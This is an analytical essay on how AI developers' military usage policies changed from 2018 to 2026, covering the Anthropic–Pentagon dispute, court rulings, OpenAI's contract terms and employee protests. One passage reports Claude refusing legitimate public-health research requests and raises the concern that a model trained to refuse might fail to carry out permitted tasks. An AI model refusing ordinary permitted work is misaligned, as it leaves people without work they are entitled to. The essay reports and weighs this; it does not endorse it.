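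The civil liberties group EPIC objected that Google had replaced its promises with vague language. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) urged the company to put preventing harm before profit. In the new language, Google does say it will follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and ask whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks.

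In 2018 Google also promised to weigh benefits against risks, but it ruled out weapons whatever the benefits. Philosophers call such a rule a side constraint because it holds however much good would come of breaking it. Since 2025 Google has been free to weigh a weapon like any other project. The reference to international law doesn't restore the constraint, because international law permits many weapons. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) reported that the revised principles still guided the company's work.

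### The contracts of 2025 and the rules now in force

Soon afterwards, the Pentagon bought from all the leading American laboratories. In June 2025 it awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it gave Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts with the same ceiling. The work was to include prototypes for both warfighting and administration. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced a revision of its general policy a month later, discussed cybersecurity, politics, law enforcement and consumer advice but not military work.

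These are the published rules in date order:

| Developer and date | Weapons | Other military work |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | No weapons meant to injure people | Allowed in many areas |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | No designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons | No battlefield management |
| OpenAI, before 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" | No "military and warfare" |
| OpenAI, from 10 January 2024 | No developing or using weapons | No specific rule |
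| Anthropic, June 2024 | No producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons | No battlefield management; exceptions by government contract |
| Google, February 2025 | No specific rule; benefits weighed against risks | Same weighing |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No developing, procuring or using weapons | National security and intelligence work needs approval |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No developing weapons, and no software for operating them | No battlefield management; exceptions by government contract |
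| OpenAI, November 2026 | Same as October 2025; case-by-case exceptions | National security, intelligence and law enforcement work needs approval |

Except at Google, developers' weapons clauses have become more detailed while their rules on other military work have loosened. Anthropic's current clause, the most specific, bars users from developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and from mounting weapons on drones or vehicles. In June 2024 the company removed the word "utilize" from its weapons clause, which then no longer mentioned the use of weapons, though the company's ban on facilitating violence may have prohibited many of the same uses. The current clause clearly covers use again.

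OpenAI's weapons clause is shorter than Anthropic's but broader in one respect, because it covers procurement. A supply officer who asks ChatGPT to compare bids for rifles breaks OpenAI's general policy, but would probably not break Anthropic's if the purchase were legal. However, OpenAI may exempt approved partners from the clause, and its principles for national security partnerships show how far an exemption might go.

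OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced these principles in July and applied them to the company's existing Pentagon work. They do not rule out offensive operations, because OpenAI thinks the same capability can count as offensive or defensive depending on its purpose and context. That view is reasonable, but it removes the distinction OpenAI had used to defend its work with Anduril. OpenAI does not rule out help with targeting either, though it promises closer scrutiny when a system does much of the targeting.

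In its principles, OpenAI says it will not support weapons that choose and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization". A human need not approve every action, as long as people decide what kind of target the system may attack, where and for how long. A fully autonomous weapon, which attacks without a human decision each time, could meet these conditions. OpenAI had ruled out using its technology to "direct autonomous weapons systems" when it announced its Pentagon agreement in February 2026. The company says the two statements are consistent. They may be, if the contract is stricter than the principles, but someone who read only the principles would not expect so firm a limit.

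### From a kind of customer to a kind of act

In January 2024, OpenAI stopped objecting to military work in general and objected instead to particular acts, whoever performed them. Read literally, its earlier policy barred a military doctor from using ChatGPT to draft a leaflet on clean water, simply because he worked for an army. The new rule allowed this but still barred a gunner from asking for help aiming.

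There is a good moral case for this. Most of an army's work resembles that of any other large organisation, and on Lepora and Goodin's account, complicity depends partly on how close a contribution comes to the wrong. The leaflet is far removed from any killing. The Intercept objected that even tools for peaceful tasks aid an institution whose main purpose is lethality. They do, but so do the army's caterers, whom few people regard as accomplices in its worst acts. The objection is stronger for work such as intelligence analysis, which may lead directly to an attack.

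OpenAI moved from restricting a type of customer to restricting particular acts, but Anthropic and Google had named acts from the beginning. All the developers are now willing to let a customer's identity count in its favour. Anthropic selects agencies for foreign intelligence work, Meta exempted American defence bodies, and OpenAI gives priority to partners who share its values. OpenAI used to treat being an army as a reason to refuse a customer, but it can now permit an army it favours to do what it forbids to everyone else. The usual justification for such exceptions is that the army belongs to a democracy.

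### The argument that democracies should lead

OpenAI wrote in October 2024 that democracies should "continue to take the lead in AI development", guided by freedom, fairness and respect for human rights. Google used nearly the same sentence four months later, with equality in place of fairness. Neither company said much about why this should lead it to work for armies. OpenAI's principles of July 2026 contain the fullest version of the argument, which one can reconstruct like this:

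1. Governments with powerful AI will gain power over governments without it.
2. Authoritarian governments will get such AI and will use it with little regard for rights or law.
3. It is better for power to lie with democracies, whose governments answer to their people.
4. Democracies cannot keep their position unless private developers supply them.
5. Supplying them, within suitable limits, will do less harm than leaving them without.

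Therefore developers should supply democratic governments, including for military purposes.

AI probably brings military power, but the advantage depends on whether the models work. If Khlaaf was right about the models of 2024, an army that relied on them in combat would have made more errors instead of becoming stronger. Her objection was always less serious for translation or logistics, where someone can check the result, and it weakens as models improve.

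Authoritarian governments will surely obtain capable AI, as the adaptation of Llama suggests, but Llama came from an American company. A developer worried about the balance of power could therefore also help by keeping its best models away from rivals. There is also the danger of an arms race, in which each side takes the other's progress as a reason to arm faster and both may end up in more danger than before. The argument in OpenAI's principles is incomplete because it doesn't address how rival governments would react to the company's military work.

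The claim that power is safer with democracies is plausible as a generalisation, but OpenAI itself warns that powerful AI in the hands of "any government" risks concentrating power and can amplify the harm of official mistakes. Elections also give a government much less reason to care about foreigners, who are usually the people its weapons hit. Israel has an elected government, so if Myers West was right about Gaza, democratic institutions did not prevent the kind of use she feared. OpenAI responds by refusing any use that facilitates war crimes or evades legal oversight. That policy helps only if somebody can see what the customer is doing, and OpenAI accepts that its own view of highly sensitive work may be limited.

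Much therefore depends on public oversight. OpenAI acknowledges that the oversight bodies need technical help, and its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced an initiative to provide it. The initiative is welcome, but it also means that OpenAI began supplying the Pentagon before the institutions meant to make this safe had the expertise they needed.

Another difficulty is that the argument is about democracies, while the policies are about America and its allies, some important ones of which are not democracies. OpenAI admits that these allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and says that strategic alignment may count in their favour but should not be decisive. A company that cared only about democratic government would have no reason to count alignment in their favour at all. OpenAI could reply that helping an undemocratic ally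 may protect democracies elsewhere. That is sometimes true, but it relies on a foreign policy judgement that voters never asked OpenAI to make.

If every leading laboratory refused military work, the Pentagon would probably fall behind, but when four laboratories hold similar contracts, one refusal does it much less harm. Democracies' need for private developers therefore implies at most that some of them should supply the Pentagon, and the others remain free to follow their consciences. People usually say that someone else will do the work to excuse a company for taking a contract, but here the same reasoning excuses a company for declining one.

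The hardest step to justify is the one from leading in AI to building weapons. Democracies could lead in AI research, cyber defence and intelligence while their companies declined to work on targeting. This was roughly Google's position from 2018 to 2025, so its belief that democracies should lead does not explain why it had to drop its promise about weapons. A defender of the change can answer that deterrence depends on weapons and that good logistics alone has never deterred anyone. That is a serious answer, but anyone who accepts it should be willing to defend AI weapons openly, which Google did not do.

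The argument is therefore a good reason for OpenAI to have dropped a ban that covered army doctors, but a much weaker reason for Google to have deleted its promise on weapons.

### The commercial explanation

A simpler explanation is that defence contracts bring in money. The Intercept called the Pentagon's business extremely lucrative, and both Suchman and Myers West pointed to Microsoft, a large defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. Fortune noted that Google changed its principles within weeks of Donald Trump's inauguration, which its chief executive attended. But the change of president cannot explain the whole trend, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all loosened their rules before the inauguration.

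The order in which OpenAI gave its reasons is suspicious. It spoke first of readability and then of cybersecurity, and published the argument from democracy only nine months after the deletion. Google did give that argument on the day, but in a post that left out the change it was supposed to justify. A company that sincerely thought it had a duty to help democracies defend themselves could have said so while removing the ban. (It might also have kept quiet for fear of its own staff, which is not quite the same as having no principle.)

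The companies' idea of democratic leadership also suits their sales plans. In a paper on its partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI says it aims to "extend and maintain our technology leadership" and to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" abroad. If democratic AI means AI built in America, promoting democracy is hard to distinguish from selling OpenAI's products.

The $200 million at stake in 2025 was a ceiling, though, and OpenAI was already earning billions a year. A first contract can lead to much larger ones, and a company that depends on Washington for favourable regulation may value goodwill more than the fee. But a company that only wanted defence revenue would have little reason to keep a ban on targeting software, as Anthropic has in its general policy. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over the limits in its contract is further evidence that it will risk some business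 to keep its restrictions.

Both motives were probably at work. Commercial interest best explains why the companies moved when they did and why two of them said so little about it. The belief in democratic leadership may have decided which governments they would serve, but this is hard to confirm because an American company could not realistically sell to the Chinese army and so gives up very little by refusing. A better test would be whether the companies would help a rich, undemocratic American ally with targeting. OpenAI's principles leave that decision to case-by-case review.

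## May a company hold a government to limits stricter than the law?

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the Pentagon shut the company out of defence work. By late November one federal court had ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon, but neither court had to decide whether Anthropic was right to insist on its limits.

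### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best account of how their relationship with its maker, Anthropic, broke down. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed.

Anthropic negotiated an exception that gave the Pentagon a looser usage policy than the public's. By January 2026 the Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but Anthropic had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's public clause on exceptions contains no such limits.

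In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an all-lawful-uses clause, a contract term that lets the customer do anything legal with the model. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions.

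Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended these two red lines on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought today's models were too unreliable to run them and the necessary oversight was missing, but he allowed that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them dependable. He therefore expected the limit on autonomous weapons to become unnecessary one day, but not the limit on surveillance.

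Amodei was responding to an ultimatum Hegseth had given him on 24 February. Hegseth told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Anthropic had until five o'clock on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. A government can need a product and still distrust its maker, but banning a product it needs would be an odd response.

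The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a post in which the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic had ruled out. Anthropic replied that the latest contract language made "virtually no progress" on preventing them, according to Fortune (2026). If Parnell was sincere, the limits would not have stopped the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted to do, which raises the questions of why it didn't accept them and why Anthropic needed them. The Pentagon's best answer is that it objected to needing a supplier's permission, and Anthropic's is that a spokesman's post doesn't bind the next secretary.

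On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed the formal determination, which was based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

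Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It had refused after Hegseth made the threat explicit, so judged by lost revenue, its two limits look much more sincere than most entries in a usage policy.

### The Maduro operation

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational software, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself gave the court press reports identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

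The record before Lin did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's competence, the legality of the raid or its morality. Michael pointed to no attempt to stop the use, and before the ban Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. The appeals judges in the second case took a more serious view. They relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

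It matters which version is right, because a supplier who asks questions about a raid is at worst a nuisance, but commanders can't rely on one who may declare the raid a breach of contract. Sending soldiers to seize a foreign leader appears to cross neither of Anthropic's red lines. If the executive did claim a breach, the claim was probably wrong, and Amodei in effect withdrew it.

### Two courts and two statutes

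Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The first lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic was not an adversary. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticising the Pentagon, and that it had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

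The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, has broader wording. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the ban under this act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks. He accepted that the company did so "with noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he also rejected the free speech claim, because he found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

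Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported a different reading.

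Katsas's reading of "manipulate" is a possible use of the word, but a very broad one. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so all of them manipulate their products in his sense, and the secretary decides which of them to exclude. Katsas could reply that choosing among risks is the secretary's job. That fairly describes defence procurement, but it leaves companies with little idea of which safeguards they can build without risking exclusion.

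Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Seventeen former national security officials supported its request a week later. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their complaint that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found the reasons afterwards. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

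Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a television interview of 20 November in which Michael was still complaining that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic's public policy does forbid them, but the Pentagon never had to work under that policy, and Lin found that Anthropic had offered to give up all but two of its restrictions. RedState, which is not hostile to the administration, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted.

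### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. It accepted the all-lawful-uses clause that Anthropic had refused, yet claimed that its deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Judging that claim requires separating the limits OpenAI added from those that only repeat existing law or Pentagon policy.

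| Subject | Term of the agreement | Does it go beyond existing law and policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The model may not take them where the same rules require human approval | No |
| Testing | Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass the tests in Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | No |
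| Private information | Intelligence work must comply with the Constitution, surveillance statutes and Pentagon directives | No |
| Domestic surveillance, added 2 March | No deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased personal data | Probably |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA, added 2 March | They need a separate agreement | Yes |
| Deployment | Only through the cloud, with OpenAI's own safeguards and cleared staff | Yes |

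Under the first four terms, the Pentagon would breach its contract if it used OpenAI's models to break the law, and OpenAI could then terminate the contract. But these terms don't stop the Pentagon from doing anything the law allows.

The March amendment is a real concession. Amodei's main example of a gap in the law was that agencies may buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. OpenAI got the Pentagon to accept that the deal prohibits surveillance using records bought this way. The drafting leaves some room for argument, because the ban covers only intentional surveillance and opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws". The scope of "domestic" is a further problem, which belongs under surveillance. Still, the Pentagon wrote a limit on domestic surveillance into OpenAI's contract within days of blacklisting another supplier for wanting one.

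OpenAI also says that the agreement refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not loosen it. The published text supports this most clearly for Directive 3000.09, which it cites by date. The weapons clause refers only to "Department policy", without a date, and a Pentagon lawyer might argue that this means the policy in force at the time. If OpenAI's reading is right, its deal would also hold the government to limits stricter than the law as soon as Congress or the Pentagon relaxed the rules. The two companies would then agree that a supplier may impose such limits, but disagree about which ones.

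### Where the line on weapons falls

Both companies say they oppose autonomous weapons, but they would not refuse the same machines. Suppose an officer sends a drone to patrol a stretch of coast for two hours and destroy any missile launcher it finds, without anyone approving the individual strikes.

Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. The drone picks its own targets and attacks them, so Anthropic would probably refuse to let Claude run it. A Pentagon lawyer could reply that the officer who set the mission is still in the loop. Anthropic has no objection to partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, so it would accept a drone that found the launcher and then waited for a soldier's approval.

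Under its July 2026 principles, OpenAI could support the coastal drone, because humans have chosen the type of target, the area and the duration. The weapons clause in its February contract permits the drone unless a law or Pentagon policy requires human control in this case. OpenAI takes from Directive 3000.09 the requirement that such systems undergo rigorous testing in realistic conditions before deployment, which a weapon meets by passing the tests. Google would weigh the drone's benefits against its risks.

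OpenAI nevertheless says flatly that its models cannot power autonomous weapons under the deal. It argues that such a weapon would need a model running on the device, and the contract provides only cloud access. This is a good practical safeguard, because a drone that depends on a distant data centre is useless once the enemy jams its signal. But it doesn't cover a weapon that stays connected, or a model in a data centre that sends targets to many weapons at once. In those cases, the protection comes from OpenAI's own filters and staff, whose decisions outsiders can't see.

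### The government's case

The most basic argument for the all-lawful-uses clause is that voters choose the people who command the army and did not choose Amodei. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the think tank that filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals court, insists that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the people. If suppliers may add conditions to the law, they may also add some that supporters of Anthropic's two limits would dislike. A supplier with other politics might forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan or to enforce a civil rights order.

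The best reply is that authority over the army doesn't include authority over everyone whose help the army would like. A printer may decline to produce recruiting posters for a war that an elected government has decided to fight. The clause also does less for democracy than it appears to, because in practice the department's own lawyers decide what counts as "lawful", often in secret, until a court or Congress corrects them. The clause therefore moves the decision from a company to officials, and voters may learn of it years later or never. Still, voters can remove a president, who can dismiss those officials but not a company's directors.

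Michael's memorandum was based more on operational reliability. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, but the evidence showed that Anthropic can't see, alter or shut down a model it has delivered to the Pentagon. Katsas raised a stronger version of the concern, that a developer can train its values into a model before delivery, and a "critical defense system" might then "fail to engage" when soldiers needed it.

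There is evidence that training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse legitimate ones. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Researchers who study dangerous diseases ask questions that sound like a terrorist's, so a model trained to refuse terrorists may also refuse researchers. A model trained never to direct an autonomous weapon might likewise refuse a permitted task that resembles it, and tests cannot cover everything a soldier may ask.

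Anthropic can answer that it fixed the problem at the health agency, that the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and that every rival model also refuses some requests. It can add that, according to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon kept using Claude in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, which suggests that the Pentagon did not expect it to fail, although replacing it in the middle of a war may have been harder than keeping it. The reliability argument therefore has some force against limits that a developer trains into its model, but almost none against limits that exist only in a contract. Lin found that the limits on Pentagon work were purely contractual, whereas Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built them into its models. Nobody outside has published tests that would settle which account is correct.

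Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military decisions. A veto stops other people from acting, and Anthropic could only withhold its own product. Hegseth himself had said that plenty of other suppliers were willing. But "veto" becomes more accurate as the number of adequate suppliers falls. If every leading laboratory adopted the same two limits, as more than 100 Google employees were urging their company to do, the limits would bind the Pentagon almost like a law made by private companies. Anthropic's defenders can't argue both that its refusal matters because Claude is the best model and that the refusal is harmless because the Pentagon can easily buy another.

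### The company's case

Anthropic first claims that it may decline work it thinks is wrong. A supplier that accepts an all-lawful-uses clause promises to help with acts it doesn't yet know about, under laws that may change. A developer that adapts its model to a customer's purposes is also more complicit in what the customer does with it, so it has more reason to ask what those purposes are.

Both of Anthropic's limits were there from the start, and for about two years they didn't stop the Pentagon from granting the company a top secret clearance. The Pentagon then asked for new terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. One can object that Anthropic had sought out the Pentagon, boasted of being first on its classified networks and let officers build their plans around Claude, so it couldn't choose which uses to support once the military relied on it. This objection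 would be strong if Anthropic had introduced its limits late.

Amodei also argued that the law lags behind what AI can do. Agencies have long been able to buy scattered records about people, and this was tolerable partly because nobody had time to read them. A capable model can assemble these records into a picture of each person's life for millions of people, which the legislators who allowed the purchases never decided to permit.

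The obvious reply is that Congress should then change the law. Amodei mentions that these purchases have drawn opposition from both parties, but that opposition hasn't become law, and a company that enforces the law it wishes Congress had passed is making policy. OpenAI leans towards this view. It says that companies should inform such decisions and "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses. Anthropic can fairly reply that it isn't enforcing anything against anyone. Until Congress acts, somebody has to decide whether Claude will do this work, and agreeing to do it is also a choice. The argument from lagging law is therefore a good reason for a temporary refusal. It doesn't justify keeping a limit after Congress has considered the matter and openly decided the other way, though the company might still refuse on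 grounds of conscience.

The claim to special knowledge supports only the weapons limit. Anthropic trained Claude and has seen it fail, so the company may know better than a general how Claude behaves in situations new to the model. Amodei told Michael in January that his proposals came from this understanding and were not an attempt to second-guess how the department runs operations.

Generals, however, know how often tired soldiers shoot the wrong people, and whether a weapon is reliable enough depends on what it would replace. A manufacturer that discovers a fault normally warns the customer and lets the customer decide, so the Pentagon could have asked for a warning instead of a prohibition. But this argument is strongest when the customer bears the risk, and here much of the risk would fall on civilians who haven't agreed to it. An engineer who believes that a bridge will collapse may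 refuse to build it even if the client has read the warning. The refusal is easier to justify if others can check the engineer's calculations, so Anthropic would have a stronger case if it published the test results on which it bases its judgement of Claude.

### Declining the contract and controlling the use

Much of the quarrel comes from confusing a company's right to decline a contract with a right to control what a customer does after the sale. Apart from the threat to use the Defense Production Act, Anthropic's right to decline was hardly in dispute. Lin wrote, as Amodei had earlier, that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. The second right is much harder to defend. We would think it absurd if a carmaker forbade its customers to drive to casinos, and worse if it could stop the engine to enforce the rule.

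A limit that both sides accept in advance falls between declining work and controlling the customer, and is closer to declining. Anthropic in effect offered to do most of the Pentagon's work and declined two jobs. The Pentagon knew the terms and could use another supplier for those two. A supplier starts to exert objectionable control when it can change the terms later, interpret them case by case or intervene during an operation.

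By that standard, the weakest part of Anthropic's position was an offer it may have meant as a compromise. According to Michael, its leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call for permission if it needed an exception to a red line. A fixed rule is easier to plan around. If an officer must call Anthropic while missiles are in the air, a private company does have a place in the chain of command, even if the call can only relax a limit.

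OpenAI's arrangement gives the supplier more control than Anthropic's did. OpenAI runs the model on cloud servers, keeps full discretion over its safeguards, updates the filters that look for forbidden uses and has its own cleared engineers involved. Anthropic handed over a fixed copy that it could not monitor or change. The Pentagon therefore chose the supplier better placed to interfere in the middle of an operation. Its officials presumably trusted OpenAI to block only unlawful uses, since OpenAI had signed the clause. That suggests they cared more about Anthropic's refusal to accept the principle than about either company's ability to interfere.

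A company may therefore hold a government to limits stricter than the law, provided that the government agrees to them beforehand, that officers can apply them without asking, and that other suppliers can do the work. The last condition may not hold for long. If one laboratory's model became so much better than the rest that no army could do without it, the laboratory would settle questions of war for the whole country through its terms of service, and Congress would have good reason to take that decision away.

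The government also has a right to stop doing business with a company, and some of what Hegseth did falls within it. A contractor's targeting software might inherit Claude's refusals, so it was reasonable for the Pentagon to want Claude out of such systems. The Pentagon had no comparable reason to forbid a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts, as Hegseth's announcement did. That part of the ban did not protect soldiers and could only cost business to Anthropic and any supplier considering the same refusal.

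## What have employee protests changed?

Employees of the large technology companies have had two clear successes against military and intelligence work. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018, and Microsoft cut off some of the cloud services it sold to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. Most other campaigns did not change the contract, and some led to protesters losing their jobs.

### Project Maven and the principles of 2018

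Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to search video from surveillance drones, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles, and insisted that the software only flagged images for human review. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the military used the results to help choose targets.

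In April 2018 The New York Times published a letter in which Google staff told their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 4,000 people eventually signed, and around a dozen resigned. Management defended the contract at first, but in June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew it when it expired the next year.

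Pichai published Google's AI Principles a few days later. They set out seven general aims, such as safety and avoiding unfair bias, and included a list headed "Applications we will not pursue". Along with its pledges on weapons and surveillance, Google ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm and anything that contravened international law and human rights.

This was much less than the staff had asked for. The clause on weapons covered only technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google could have argued that the principal purpose of the Maven software was to save analysts' time, so the principles may well have allowed the very project that had caused the revolt. They did cost Google something, however. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that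 it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. (It also lacked some of the necessary government certifications.)

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, notably the software company Palantir. The protest therefore changed Google's conduct but apparently not the military's use of drones. Google kept its pledges on weapons and surveillance for more than six and a half years, until it deleted them in February 2025.

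### Project Nimbus and the dismissals of 2024

Under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its armed forces. On 16 April 2024 employees who wanted Google to drop the contract occupied parts of its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 50 within a week. Some of those dismissed said they had only been standing nearby. Google kept the contract, and Pichai told staff that the office was no place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

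A month later, nearly 200 staff at Google's DeepMind laboratory, about 5 per cent of its workforce, signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations, investigate whether armed forces were using DeepMind's technology, and set up a new governance body. They argued that such work broke the company's AI Principles, which were then still in force. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that Google had taken no decisive action. Google said that Nimbus was not directed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. One signatory called this statement "so specifically unspecific" that staff learned nothing from it.

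The Nimbus contract also made a concession unlikely. Israeli officials said in 2021 that it barred the suppliers from shutting down services because of boycott pressure, or from refusing service to particular parts of the government. If that is right, Google had already agreed not to do most of what the protesters were asking for.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft employees ran a similar campaign from 2024, called No Azure for Apartheid after the company's cloud service. They wanted Microsoft to end all its contracts with the Israeli military. They interrupted executives' speeches, held vigils and set up a camp at headquarters, and Microsoft dismissed several of them. In May 2025 the company announced that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

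That August, The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, kept a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure servers in Europe. Microsoft ordered a new review. Later that month, protesters occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, and lost their jobs for it. On 25 September, Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He based the decision on Microsoft's standard terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

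Smith gave the newspaper some of the credit, saying its reporters had sources with information that Microsoft could not see, in part because it had promised its customers privacy. The protesters had made a general accusation for over a year without success, while the reporters described one unit and one archive and got a result in seven weeks. The protests had still made the subject embarrassing and had already obliged Microsoft to investigate once. But Microsoft ended only those services and went on working for the Israeli military. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 planned to move the archive to Amazon's cloud, so the people whose calls it contained may have gained little.

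### The letters of 2026

When the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum in February 2026, staff at rival developers Google and OpenAI published an open letter entitled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. They had an unusual reason to protest, because each company could undercut the others. They wrote of the Pentagon's negotiators, "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026).

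The first signatories were nearly 50 people from OpenAI and 175 from Google, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Fortune (2026) counted nearly 900 signatories by 10 March. But OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, while people were still signing.

OpenAI then faced dissent among its researchers, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March the company announced its amendment on domestic surveillance. The amendment is probably the most concrete result of any protest in 2026, although nobody can separate the effect of the staff from that of the customers who left.

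The talks lasted longer at Google. On Monday 27 April, more than 560 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses on a classified network "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". DeepMind staff coordinated the letter. Two-fifths of the signatories worked in the AI division, about as many worked in the cloud business, and more than 18 held senior posts, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*.

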